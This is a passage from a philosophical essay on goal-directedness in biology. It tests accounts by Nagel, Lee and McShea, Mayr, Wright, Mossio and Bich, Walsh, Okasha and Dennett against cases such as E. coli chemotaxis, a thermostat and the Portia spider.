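These examples are good objections to Nagel, but they don't rule out every condition of this kind. Perry's old requirement, that a disturbance must release energy the system holds in reserve, would exclude all these pendulums. The magnet pulls on the bob all the time, whereas a slowing engine makes its governor admit more steam. But Perry's requirement would still count the toilet cistern as goal-directed.

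Bedau thinks that goal-directedness also requires value, and the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl does nobody any good. He imagines an animal with a balance organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in a bowl on a table, but its movement now benefits the animal, so the organ belongs to a goal-directed system. If he is right, measuring the marble's behaviour could not settle whether a goal is involved.

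A defender of the pattern view could reply that we should measure the behaviour of the animal, which regains its balance after a push, unlike an ordinary bowl. Bedau answers that being part of a larger system is not enough, since a solar system might contain something like the marble and still have no goals. But the defender was relying on what the larger system does after a disturbance, not on its size, and nothing in Bedau's description of the solar system recovers from a push as the animal does. The defender is still calling the animal goal-directed because it recovers from a disturbance, which is the reason Nagel refused to accept for the marble.

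### Measuring a bacterium and a person

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition aside. They took two cases that people generally agree are goal-directed and measured how persistent and plastic each was. They treat persistence as a bias towards the goal, over and above chance:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and *R* is the share of moves that would do so by chance. Persistence, *P*, is 1 if every move brings the system closer and 0 if the system does no better than chance. *R* depends on the surroundings. It is 0.5 for something free to move either way along a line, but one third for a counter on the edge of a grid if only one of its three possible moves brings it closer. In a corner where every possible move brings the counter closer, *R* is 1 and *P* is undefined.

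The first case was *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel, with attractant in a reservoir at one end and none at the other. The cells cannot use the attractant, MeAsp, as food. Lee and McShea used recordings from Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik's laboratory and looked only at movement along the channel. They noted each cell's position every half second, discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, and divided the channel into eleven bands.

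In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient, or 52.3%. With *R* at 0.5, this gives a persistence of (0.523 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.045. Most bands had a persistence near 0.04. The band with the most attractant had roughly zero and the one with the least had 0.16, probably because the camera lost some tracks near the edges of its view. A typical cell therefore moved up the gradient on about 52 of every 100 moves. This bias is very small, but chance would hardly ever produce it so consistently over tens of thousands of moves.

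Plasticity compares the system with a perfect one that heads straight for its goal:

Q = 1/S

Lee and McShea plotted the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and took the slope of the best-fitting line as *S*. A perfect system has a slope of 1 and so a plasticity of 1. For the bacteria, they arbitrarily set the finish line at position 300 in the channel, measured from the end with the most attractant. Starting 10 units further away added about 14 units to the path (*S* = 1.401), for a plasticity of 0.714. With the finish line at position 100, the slope was 1.994 and the plasticity was 0.502.

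The cells' paths are surprisingly direct given that their moves are so close to random. Lee and McShea take this contrast as a sign that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and suggest that goal-directedness has several components, as intelligence does on some accounts. In principle, persistence can be high while plasticity is low, as when someone zigzags so finely that almost every step gains a little ground.

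But the high plasticity of the bacteria may be due to which tracks were counted. The calculation includes only cells that reached the finish line while the camera was following them. Cells that started far away and wandered would often not arrive in time, so long paths would be missing mainly at the larger starting distances. This would flatten the slope and raise the plasticity. Lee and McShea acknowledge that such cells are under-represented but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope. One could check by drawing a second finish line further down the gradient and calculating the plasticity of cells that happened to cross it while moving away from the attractant. If it were almost as high, the original result would reflect the choice of tracks more than chemotaxis.

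The second case was a person searching for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person moved one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid 40 times, always starting from the centre. Between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves were good, or 65.4%. Because of the grid and its edges, only 37.9% would have been good by chance, so persistence was (0.654 − 0.379)/(1 − 0.379), or 0.44. If Lee and McShea had assumed a chance rate of one half, they would have got 0.31.

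The person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 units. It was higher within about four units, where the person could usually feel the heat. Further away, the person still did better than chance, partly by avoiding the edges to cover new ground. Persistence varied widely beyond 12 units, where there were few moves to count.

The person's plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of distance added 5.7 steps to the search. The grid partly explains this low value, since Lee and McShea measured distance in a straight line but counted steps along the grid. A source three units across and four up was five units away but took at least seven steps to reach.

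Taken at face value, these figures would make the person several times as persistent as the bacterium and about a quarter as plastic. Lee and McShea warn against this comparison because the organisms and their surroundings were so different. The measures are better suited to comparing similar cases, such as two related species of migrating bird or the same bacterium in two gradients.

Lee and McShea also say that their measures cannot be used to decide whether something is goal-directed. They propose no minimum score, and the investigator has to know where the goal is before counting any moves. A score would not be enough, because the marble's score depends on the bowl, even though the marble seems no more likely to have a goal in one bowl than in another. In a bowl of syrup, it would creep straight to the bottom and score 1 on both measures, far above *E. coli*. In a smooth, dry bowl, it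 would roll back and forth many times, moving away from the bottom about half the time, and its persistence would be close to zero.

The results are more useful as evidence against the assumption that a system either has a goal or does not. The person's persistence varied with distance, and a bacterium's could vary with the steepness of the gradient. But a more precise value of *P* will not help explain what a bacterium has that a marble in syrup lacks.

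### Missing and impossible goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal-object against the idea that negative feedback is central to goal-directedness. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but something that does not exist cannot send out signals to guide the search. The pattern view avoids this version of the objection because it does not require a signal from the goal.

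But Lee and McShea's persistence is a bias towards a place or state, and the Grail has no location. We could measure a knight's progress towards a castle where he expects to find it. To explain why he then leaves for another castle, we have to mention his beliefs, which the record of his movements does not include. Lee and McShea accept that their measures would be difficult to apply to human desires and the thoughts that follow from them.

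The objection is less serious for organisms without beliefs. The bacteria in the channel of MeAsp could move towards a real peak of concentration, even though there was no food there. An observer who says they were looking for food faces the same problem as with the knight, but can avoid it by saying they were moving towards attractant.

In 1984 Douglas Ehring objected that a system can have a goal it cannot reach. Nagel required the system to be able to find a combination of variables that attains the goal, which seems too strict. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C on a day when its heater can warm the room only to 12 °C, then on Nagel's account it apparently no longer has the goal of reaching 20 °C, even though it keeps the heater running at full power.

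Nagel's phrase "within certain limits" provides a partial answer. The heater would reach 20 °C on a milder day, and it has the same disposition on the cold one. The answer also covers the panting animal, which in steady heat never gets back to the temperature at which panting starts. In principle, persistence can be measured even if the system never reaches its goal, because the formula only counts moves towards the goal. The same is not true of plasticity, which Lee and McShea calculate from trajectories that reach the goal.

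Mathematicians have proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can trisect every angle. Someone looking for such a method may be very persistent in the ordinary sense, trying one approach after another, but no attempt gets closer to success and no change in circumstances would help. Here the goal can only be something the person has in mind, as Richard Taylor thought. This is good evidence that the pattern view does not cover all human purposes. It is only weak evidence against applying the view to bacteria or kidneys, because they give us no reason to attribute impossible goals to them.

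### Direction from an outside field

Some philosophers have responded to the third objection, that the definitions admit too much, by accepting more cases instead of tightening the conditions. Tugby (2024) calls thermostats arguably goal-directed, then extends the idea to the water and rock cycles. Daniel McShea, who has been developing his own theory since 2012, is willing to count the marble as goal-directed.

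On McShea's theory, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger physical structure, a field, which guides it wherever it is. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, give the chemical gradient around a bacterium as an example. Because the gradient extends over a large area, it can affect the cell's course from any starting point, which explains plasticity. The gradient also remains after a grain of sand knocks the cell aside, which explains persistence. Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as typical signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

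Fields come in many forms. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes how a dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball away from the pile in a straight line. In a fruit fly embryo, gradients of messenger RNA guide the division of the body into segments. A gene inside a single cell could not do this alone, because it contains no information about the cell's position in the embryo.

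Babcock and McShea hold that the direction always comes from outside the organism. They grant that a bacterium needs its internal machinery, but say that nothing inside it contains information about nutrient concentration that could orient it up the gradient. They are right that without a gradient the proteins would lead the cell nowhere in particular. But the claim about information is too strong, because it overlooks the short-term memory held in the receptors' methyl groups. A cell whose motors responded in the opposite way would drift down the same gradient. The gradient and the machinery together determine where the cell goes, so we cannot identify its goal from the gradient alone.

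The theory also offers an answer to Scheffler. In *Teleology*, McShea suggests that a want is itself a field, a large-scale brain state that surrounds and directs thought. Someone searching for the Grail would then be guided by something real, even though the Grail does not exist. McShea says he is speculating, and the idea needs evidence that wants have this physical form.

Babcock and McShea discuss a ball in a funnel, which is equivalent here to the marble in its bowl. Gravity is the field, and the ball reaches the bottom from any starting point and despite any knocks. They conclude that the ball is "to some degree teleological". A ball in a tube only slightly wider than itself is not, because it has almost no room to deviate and so almost no errors to correct. The ball in the funnel deviates only when something bumps it, whereas a bacterium deviates partly because of tumbles and changes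 of direction that originate inside the cell. Babcock and McShea therefore rank the ball far below an organism, though on the same scale.

This is consistent, and it means they don't have to repair Nagel's condition. The theory still excludes some things, such as one billiard ball striking another. But they also say that gravity directs small bodies towards the centre of a large one, which seems to make the falling stone goal-directed again, if only slightly. Someone who thinks physics was right to stop describing stones this way will see that as a reason to reject the theory.

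McShea explains how such systems work from moment to moment and leaves the origin of their machinery to natural selection, which he says does not direct a bacterium while it is swimming. That is true, but a history of selection is also one of the clearest differences between the bacterium and the ball. The bacterium's ancestors left descendants partly because of how they swam.

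## The view that biological goals come from selection or self-maintenance

Imagine that molecules in a flask come together by chance and form a bacterium identical to an evolved *E. coli* cell, with the same DNA, the same receptors and the same number of methyl groups on each receptor. It would adapt to aspartate and drift up a gradient as the evolved cell does, so Lee and McShea's measures could not distinguish the two. But the assembled cell has no ancestors, and none of its parts exists because earlier cells swam well. Philosophers more often discuss a human version, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a man that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp.

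Both cells have the same mechanism, so anyone who says they differ in purpose must be relying on something else. Many philosophers think present behaviour cannot settle what a process is for, but they disagree about what does. Some look to an organism's ancestors, some to how it maintains itself, and some to the organism as an agent that responds to what its surroundings offer.

### Teleonomy and the genetic program

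The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could discuss the end-directedness of organisms without suggesting that ends act as causes. Okasha explains that the word also separated the end-directedness of organisms, which biologists could still accept, from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan.

In 1974 Mayr gave the word a narrower meaning, defining a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program" (quoted in Nahas). He mainly meant a genetic program, a set of instructions in DNA that natural selection built up over many generations and that guides the organism's development and behaviour. He called a program closed if the genes fix its instructions and open if learning can modify them. He also required an endpoint at which the process stops, and one of his examples was a bacterium moving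 to an area with more oxygen. He thought negative feedback only makes such a process more precise.

If the genetic program explains what a bacterium aims at, it should contain that goal, but a goal is hard to find in the DNA of *E. coli*. The DNA specifies the proteins of the chemotaxis pathway, but no stretch of it describes a higher concentration of attractant. It does not even fix the tumbling frequency to which a cell returns, since genetically identical cells return to different frequencies. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, give another objection, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who thought it arbitrary to single out the genome when all the cell's other processes also help to maintain the cell. They consider "program" a troublesome metaphor.

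Mayr's defenders can point out that real programs often contain no statement of their goals either. A homing torpedo's program needs a rule for turning the rudder towards a noise, but it need not refer to ships. This is fair, but it means that nobody can discover the goal just by reading the program. One has to either run it and see where the system ends up, which is the pattern view again, or ask why the program exists.

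Mayr's definition, taken literally, covers the assembled bacterium, because its DNA operates exactly as the evolved cell's does. The bacterium would not count if its program had to be a product of natural selection. Mayr probably did not require that of everything with a goal, since Okasha reports that Mayr wanted to include the workings of a clock.

### Wright's analysis and selected effects

Larry Wright, whose plankton illustrated how goal and function might differ, defined function by asking why a thing is there. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, quote the formula from his 1976 book, which developed an analysis he had published in 1973. The function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

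1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not why animals have hearts, so making noise is not the heart's function.

The formula allows for malfunction because the reason a thing is there can still hold after the thing stops working. A heart that has stopped pumping is still in the body because hearts pump, so it still has that function and is failing to perform it. If only present effects mattered, the heart would have lost its function. This works as long as X stands for a kind of thing. A heart that was defective from the start has never pumped, so neither condition is true of that particular heart, although both are true of hearts in general.

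Some things that have no function also meet Wright's conditions. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, yet nobody would say it has a function.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with both difficulties by appealing to natural selection. On their view, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of the trait. A defective heart has the function of pumping because its owner's ancestors survived and bred partly thanks to hearts that pumped. The leak has no function because it does not descend from earlier leaks that selection favoured for releasing gas.

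Selected effects provide the standard of correctness that the feedback equation lacked. If a mutation leaves CheB unable to remove methyl groups, we can call this a malfunction, provided that earlier cells left more descendants because their CheB did remove them. But some features of the cell may have no such standard. Since cells can climb gradients about equally well at different tumbling frequencies, natural selection may never have favoured one in particular. A cell that tumbled 0.7 times per second might then be unusual without malfunctioning.

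On this view, nothing in the assembled bacterium would have a function. Its CheY makes the motors reverse, but the bacterium has no ancestors in which natural selection could have favoured CheY. Its parts could not malfunction either. If its CheB stopped working, the cell would climb gradients badly and might starve, but CheB would not have failed to do anything it was supposed to do.

This could change within days. In good conditions, *E. coli* can divide about every twenty minutes, or some seventy times a day. Suppose that some of the cell's descendants were mutants without working CheY, and that they left fewer offspring because they could not find food. CheY would then begin to have a function, even though it worked exactly as it had in the first cell.

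If a function has to explain why a part is there, CheY can have a function in the evolved cell but not in the assembled one, strange as that sounds. CheY is in the evolved cell partly because of what it did for earlier cells, but it is in the assembled cell by accident. If technicians had deliberately copied an evolved cell, the copy's CheY would have a function immediately under Wright's original formula, because they would have included it for what it does.

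Mossio and colleagues object that attributing a function to a part because of past selection gives no information about the organism as it is now. A cell assembled from scratch, with no history of selection, would die without its membrane, yet on the selected-effect view the membrane would have no function. Millikan and Neander defend the selected-effect view by arguing that a part's present usefulness is not enough to distinguish its function from an effect that merely happens to be useful.

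One alternative, the causal role account, relies only on the present. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, this account defines a function as any causal role that a part plays in a complex system, and it has appeared alongside the selected-effect account in the philosophical literature since the 1980s. CheY in both cells would then have the function of making tumbles more likely. But that is only what CheY does, which the description of the mechanism already includes.

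### Parts that help maintain what maintains them

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno keep Wright's idea that a part is there because of what it does, but they apply it within a single lifetime. They say a part has a function if it helps maintain a system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the part, and the system also makes other distinct parts that contribute in different ways. A heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body maintains the heart. An evolved bacterium makes its own flagella, which carry it to food that supplies the energy and materials for making more proteins. Oxygen also helps maintain an animal, but the animal doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful and deny that it has a function.

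This often leads to the same functions as the selected-effect account, but the two disagree about traits whose usefulness has changed. If natural selection favoured an organ that no longer helps the organism, Millikan and Neander would say it still has its function, whereas Mossio and colleagues would say it no longer has one. If an old organ starts to help in a new way, Mossio and colleagues can recognise the new function before natural selection has had time to act. They even allow that noses may have a secondary function of supporting glasses, because glasses are part of a more complex way in which some people maintain themselves.

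Mossio and Bich extend the account from the functions of parts to the goal of the whole system, and they identify that goal with the conditions for the system's existence. They rely on the idea of constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up in it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction or a pipe directs water. In an organism, the constraints depend on one another. For example, DNA serves as a template for proteins, and the membrane keeps a high concentration of the molecules needed to make them inside the cell. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence closure, and they think it makes an organism's activity goal-directed.

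Closure requires more than a circle of causes. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and water evaporates from lakes to form clouds that produce rain. But the slope of the ground, which channels the rivers, does not depend on the cycle to exist. A river may carve its bed deeper, but the cycle would go on even if it did not. Mossio and Bich therefore deny that the water cycle has a goal.

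The assembled bacterium does have closure, so on this account its proteins should have much the same functions as those of the evolved cell. At first, however, the cell has not made or maintained any of its parts, so a strict reading of the requirement would leave its first CheY molecules without a function until the cell had begun to maintain them. That would probably take hours at most, and requiring only that the cell be able to produce such molecules would avoid the delay. Either way, the account adds little or nothing to the mechanism except a rule for deciding which of the mechanism's effects are functions.

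Reproduction is harder to accommodate, because the proteins that divide a bacterium in two do not help to maintain that bacterium. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual, and suggest that these traits help to maintain a larger system made up of successive generations. They admitted in 2009 that they had no worked-out theory of such systems. The assembled cell does not yet belong to a series of generations, so its division proteins might have no function until it has descendants. History would then matter for reproduction, though it hardly matters for swimming.

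Mossio and colleagues also derive a standard of success from self-maintenance, since an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. But this "must" only states a condition for continuing to exist. A snowman must stay cold or it will melt, and we do not count melting as a failure on its part. They could answer that an organism, unlike a snowman, lasts only because of what it does. That difference is real, but it does not explain why ceasing to exist should count as failing.

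### The candle flame

A candle flame also helps keep itself burning. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for combustion and vaporises more wax, and its air currents bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases. If self-maintenance is the source of goals, the flame seems to have a goal.

Mossio and colleagues replied in 2009 that the parts of a flame have no functions, because the flame is a single pattern that does not make distinct parts contributing in different ways. This explains why nobody asks what part of a flame is for, but it does not deal with goals, because they also held that the flame's circular causation was enough for teleology. In 2014 Mossio and Bich reported that researchers disagree about whether flames, hurricanes and similar systems really constrain themselves. If these systems do, Mossio and Bich would accept that they have ends in a minimal sense. They note that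 accounts based on natural selection may have a similar problem, since Bedau argued that some crystals could reproduce, vary and undergo selection.

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) now thinks closure alone is too permissive. He adds regulatory control, in which some parts respond to conditions inside or outside the system by changing what other parts do, which helps maintain the whole. For instance, a cell makes ATP only when its ATP level is low and it needs energy. Bich's simplest example of a regulatory part is a kinase, an enzyme that transfers phosphate, as CheA does.

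Requiring regulatory control seems to exclude the candle. A flame burns lower in thin air, but no separate part of it turns the burning down, and nothing conserves wax when little is left. Bich also argues that the overall pattern of such systems is only an effect and plays no causal part in maintaining them. That may be true of a whirlpool, but it is hard to believe of a flame, whose heat vaporises its own fuel. The argument from regulation is better, and evidence from cells supports it. However, it makes goals depend partly on something like the feedback of 1943, so Bich also needs self-maintenance to explain why a regulated machine does not have goals of its own.

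### The organism as an agent

The philosopher Denis Walsh starts from the whole organism, which he treats as an agent with goals. As Moss and Nicholson summarise his view, an organism's means and its goal are related in a stable way, much as a mechanism is related to its effect. For example, if someone moved the attractant to the other end of Lee and McShea's channel, the bacteria would drift the other way.

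Fermín Fulda applied this approach in a 2017 paper on bacterial cognition. He argued that people who debate whether bacteria think often assume that only a thinker can be an agent, so they have to treat a bacterium as either a mere machine or a mind. Fulda instead defined agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer an organism. A patch of aspartate offers *E. coli* food, and the cell can respond to it as food without having beliefs about it.

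Nahas builds on this ecological account. He argues that an agent pursues a way of life, meaning that its many goal-directed activities fit together over its life cycle. On this view, the bacterium's goals belong to the whole cell, and its receptors could contribute to them but would have none of their own. Investigators would therefore be less free than under the 1943 method to choose the object, and with it the goal.

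On the ecological account, the assembled bacterium would presumably be an agent as soon as it began to swim, even if it had no ancestors and had not yet replaced any of its parts. The account adds to the mechanism a relation between the whole cell and its surroundings, and that relation is the same for both cells.

Bich objects that Walsh assumes teleology and so does not explain it. The notion of an affordance makes this objection more serious. Aspartate is an affordance for the cell only if the cell has a use for it, and having a use for something seems to involve having a goal. If we identify the goal by the affordances and the affordances by the goal, we cannot use either to discover whether something is an agent.

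Bich grants that Walsh has a different aim, which is to use the goals of organisms to explain other things, such as evolution. Scientists often succeed with explanations of this kind. Geneticists used genes to explain inheritance for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. But they could infer the presence of a gene from breeding experiments, and it is less clear how to test for agency. If the test is just persistence and plasticity, the marble in the bowl would pass it too.

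Nahas recognises this risk, saying that the ecological account treats agency as something we can observe and may leave unclear which systems qualify. The organisational account is more explicit about how purposes are physically possible, but he thinks it allows a narrower range of explanations in terms of goals. His idea of a way of life does exclude the marble, which has only one activity, and include a bacterium, whose swimming, feeding, growing and dividing fit together. But if these activities fit together only because they keep bacteria alive and reproducing, the ecological account depends on self-maintenance or reproduction after all. To avoid this, Nahas would need to say what else unites them.

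### A thermostat by the same standards

A thermostat satisfies Wright's formula, because it is on the wall because it keeps the room at the set temperature, and the steady temperature is a consequence of its being there. If a bad sensor makes it overheat the room, it is malfunctioning, because nobody put it there to do that. Mayr would probably count it too if he counted clocks. But natural selection did not produce thermostats, so a selected-effect theorist has to extend the account to things that people design and copy. A thermostat that formed by chance would control the heating just as well and would be in the same position as the assembled bacterium.

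The organisational account treats a thermostat differently from a mammal that regulates its temperature. A warm room does not help build or repair a thermostat, so the thermostat's activity does not maintain the thermostat itself. Mossio and Bich therefore call its purpose extrinsic, meaning that it comes from a designer or user. They criticise the cybernetic definition because it does not distinguish between a range that a designer chose for a controlled variable, such as a thermostat's dial setting, and a range that the system needs in order to exist, such as a mammal's temperature limits.

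This distinction becomes less clear if we include the owner. A thermostat may keep an old man from freezing in winter, and he may replace its batteries because he wants it to keep working. The house and the man together then look like a system whose parts help maintain one another. Mossio and colleagues would have trouble ruling out this larger system, since they allow glasses and medical diagnosis to be part of how people maintain themselves. But the system includes a living person, so the thermostat's function still depends on an organism.

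Nahas would also explain the thermostat through the person. In his view, a statement about function explains why something takes part in an agent's goal-directed activity. The man is trying to stay warm, and the thermostat plays a part in that. No further fact about the thermostat gives it a goal of its own.

Bich extends Jonas's objection to the feedback mechanisms inside organisms. He thinks that these mechanisms, taken by themselves, can serve a purpose but not have one of their own. The objection applies to the methylation loop as much as to the thermostat. If researchers could keep receptors, CheA, CheR and CheB working in a test tube with a supply of fuel, the loop would still return receptor activity to its set point after they added aspartate. But it would no longer help maintain a cell, and the researchers would have to keep replacing its parts.

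## The view that goals are projected onto organisms or used as shorthand

The accounts based on selection, self-maintenance and agency all assume that organisms really have goals or functions, and try to explain where these come from. Perhaps the biologist supplies the goal instead, which could mean several things. The sentence "the cell is making for the food" may be the product of a bias, in which case biologists should delete it and describe the receptors. It may be false but worth keeping as a heuristic because it suggests good experiments. Or it may be true as a short description of a regularity, much as "the storm is moving north" is true although no single parcel of air makes the whole journey.

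Each claim needs its own evidence. Experiments showing that people overuse purpose words would support the charge of bias, but they wouldn't show that any given use is wrong. Defending a heuristic requires examples of what researchers found with its help, while defending a description requires showing that it predicts something.

### What goal-directed processes have in common

Okasha notes that Mayr and Nagel both thought they knew which processes were goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those examples. They took goal-directedness to be a natural kind, a category that, like gold, exists whether or not anyone recognizes it. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this. Biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", although it is common in neuroscience and psychology. The examples are also very mixed, and include the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature, migration,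 a person writing an article and a running engine. Finally, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, and scientists and philosophers might do the same.

Okasha therefore suggests that the items on the list may have nothing in common except our reaction to them. A tadpole turning into a frog looks to us like a process that someone designed to produce a frog. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that such a process counts as goal-directed if it comes from an inner state sufficiently like a desire. On Okasha's suggestion, the tadpole needs no such state, because its development only has to look designed to us.

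The argument from variety seems overstated. Okasha writes that understanding how one of these processes works tells us nothing about the others. But Yi and colleagues used what engineers knew about integral control to analyse *E. coli*, and El-Samad and colleagues applied the same reasoning to calcium regulation in dairy cows. Still, only some of the processes on the list involve integral feedback, and mammals probably don't use it even to regulate their temperature.

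### Looking for the destination inside *E. coli*

Okasha thinks goal-directedness could still be a natural kind if the processes shared something internal. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. For example, a system might compare this state with its actual state and change the latter to match. The representation need not be conscious. This proposal explains why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed. It also explains how the salmon can have the goal of reaching a stream that has dried up, because a representation can outlast the thing it represents. Okasha leaves open whether the proposal works for development and physiology. For the tadpole's development to qualify, some state of the genome would presumably have to represent a frog, which is controversial.

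*E. coli* is a good test because biologists know the parts of its pathway. None of them represents a place, or a concentration at which the cell should stop. The methyl groups on the receptors are the most plausible representation of anything, since their number reflects the concentrations the cell has recently met, but they record where the cell has been. The level of phosphorylated CheY reflects whether conditions are getting better or worse. The cell compares the present concentration with a recent one, but neither is a goal. The set point for receptor activity is not a goal either, since no molecule holds it and it is the same beside the food as far away from it.

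The receptors have the right shape to bind aspartate, but this doesn't mean they represent it as the thing to find. They would have the same shape in a cell whose motors responded the opposite way, and that cell would swim away from aspartate.

If goals require an inner representation of the goal state, bacterial chemotaxis has no goal, whereas a thermostat with a dial may well have one. This is awkward because Mayr used a bacterium swimming towards oxygen as an example of a goal-directed process. Okasha says that if the proposal picks out the wrong class of processes, we should conclude that they do not form a natural kind. A defender of the proposal could instead deny that bacterial chemotaxis is goal-directed. But if Romanovsky is right that no part of the brain stores a target temperature, the defender would probably have to say the same about the regulation of body temperature.

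### Purpose statements under time pressure

The best-known evidence that scientists share the bias comes from *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), by the psychologists Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston. Physical scientists explicitly reject explanations of natural phenomena that appeal to purposes, such as that rain falls so that plants can grow. The psychologists tested whether physical scientists would accept more of these explanations when they had little time to think. If people prefer such explanations by default and training only teaches them to suppress that preference, scientists should accept more of them under time pressure.

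The scientists did accept more such statements under time pressure. Humanities academics showed the same tendency in a follow-up study described in The Psychologist. They accepted fewer of the statements than college students, but no more than the physical scientists. Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that a scientific education does no more to reduce unwarranted ideas about purpose than a long education in the humanities. The comparison with students is weaker evidence about education, because future academics may already have differed from other students before their training.

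Rottman et al. (2017) point out that if the tendency is part of human nature, it should also appear in a society such as China, which has very different philosophical and religious traditions. They cite a growing body of research supporting a resilient bias, but several of the papers are by Kelemen, so the support is less independent than it may appear from the number of papers.

These experiments give biologists a reason to check their purpose statements, but they don't show that the statements are false. People can see purpose where there is none and still be right about it elsewhere. The participants were responding quickly to explanations that the psychologists already considered unwarranted, whereas a biologist who writes that a cell swims towards aspartate has had months to think about it and can see the drift up the gradient in recordings. The charge of bias is stronger against the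 inference from "it drifts towards aspartate" to "it does so in order to feed".

### *Portia* and its detours

Okasha's example of a misleading purpose explanation was the jumping spider *Portia*, which seems to plan a route to its prey but, on his account, just follows a rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Other experiments make this example less convincing. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which each spider started on top of a tower. From there it could see two boxes, one containing lures made from prey spiders and the other pieces of leaf. A raised walkway led to each box. To reach the lures without getting wet, the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from them and find the start of the correct walkway.

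After each spider left the top of the tower, the experimenters removed the lures and the leaves. Of the 266 spiders that chose a walkway, 251 chose the correct one. Each spider had only one trial, so it could not have learned the route by trial and error. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that this setup gave statistically significant results for all fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spider tested. In an earlier study, *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) put a gap in one of two routes, and the spiders chose the complete route after looking at both.

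On the ground the spider could no longer see any prey, so a rule that depends only on what it sees at each moment can't explain its choice of walkway. It must have retained some information from the tower, perhaps only the direction of the pole where the correct walkway began. It could well have used a rule about horizontal lines to pick that pole while scanning. "It planned its route" and "it followed a simple rule" may therefore both be partly right.

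*Portia* is no longer a clear case of a purpose explanation misleading researchers. The idea that the spider was planning gave experimenters a reason to take the lures away, and someone satisfied with the simple rule would have had little reason to do so. This supports the view that goal talk is a heuristic. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* also uses *Portia* to argue that researchers should choose their starting assumption based on what they already know about an animal. *Portia* hunts other spiders, which behave in many different ways, and jumping spiders have an unusually large brain region for learning and memory. Assuming that *Portia* has a simple mechanism until someone proves otherwise is therefore not a neutral choice.

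### The organism as if it had one purpose

Okasha defends goal talk as a heuristic in evolutionary biology. He asks what biologists gain by saying that a worker honeybee wants the queen's offspring reared, when they can already state the function of its egg-eating. He answers that wants, unlike functions, apply to the whole organism rather than to its traits. Talk of wants therefore assumes that the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits contribute to the same overall end.

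This assumption can fail. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all sperm carrying a Y chromosome. This benefits the X chromosome but leaves the fly with far fewer viable sperm. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. Asking what the ant is trying to achieve would give a confusing answer, because its foraging keeps it alive and its climbing puts it in danger.

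Treating organisms as agents can fail in this way, but it usually works because the genes within an organism mostly benefit from the same outcomes. This is partly because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. Okasha calls this shared interest a real pattern that talk of functions alone does not capture. On his view, the heuristic is useful because it reflects this pattern, so it is close to a short description of it.

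### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will behave as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

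Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense. Whether something has beliefs is then an objective matter, but we can find out only by trying this strategy and seeing how well it predicts. He applies it to clams, thermostats and apple trees, advising gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also applies it to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. If having a goal requires only that the strategy works, lightning has a goal. The word "voluminously" may exclude lightning, because there is so little about it to predict, but a thermostat would probably fail that standard too.

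The intentional stance also leads to a wrong prediction about *E. coli* at first. Suppose that the cell wants attractant and believes that conditions are getting worse. A rational agent would turn round, but the cell tumbles and sets off in a random direction. To predict correctly from the stance that the cell will tumble sooner when conditions get worse, we have to add that it cannot tell where the attractant is or choose which way to go, and we know these limits from studying how it swims. The stance also does not let us predict what will happen to a cell that loses CheB. Dennett accepted this limitation in *Intentional Systems*, where he wrote that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance.

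### Patterns that are really there

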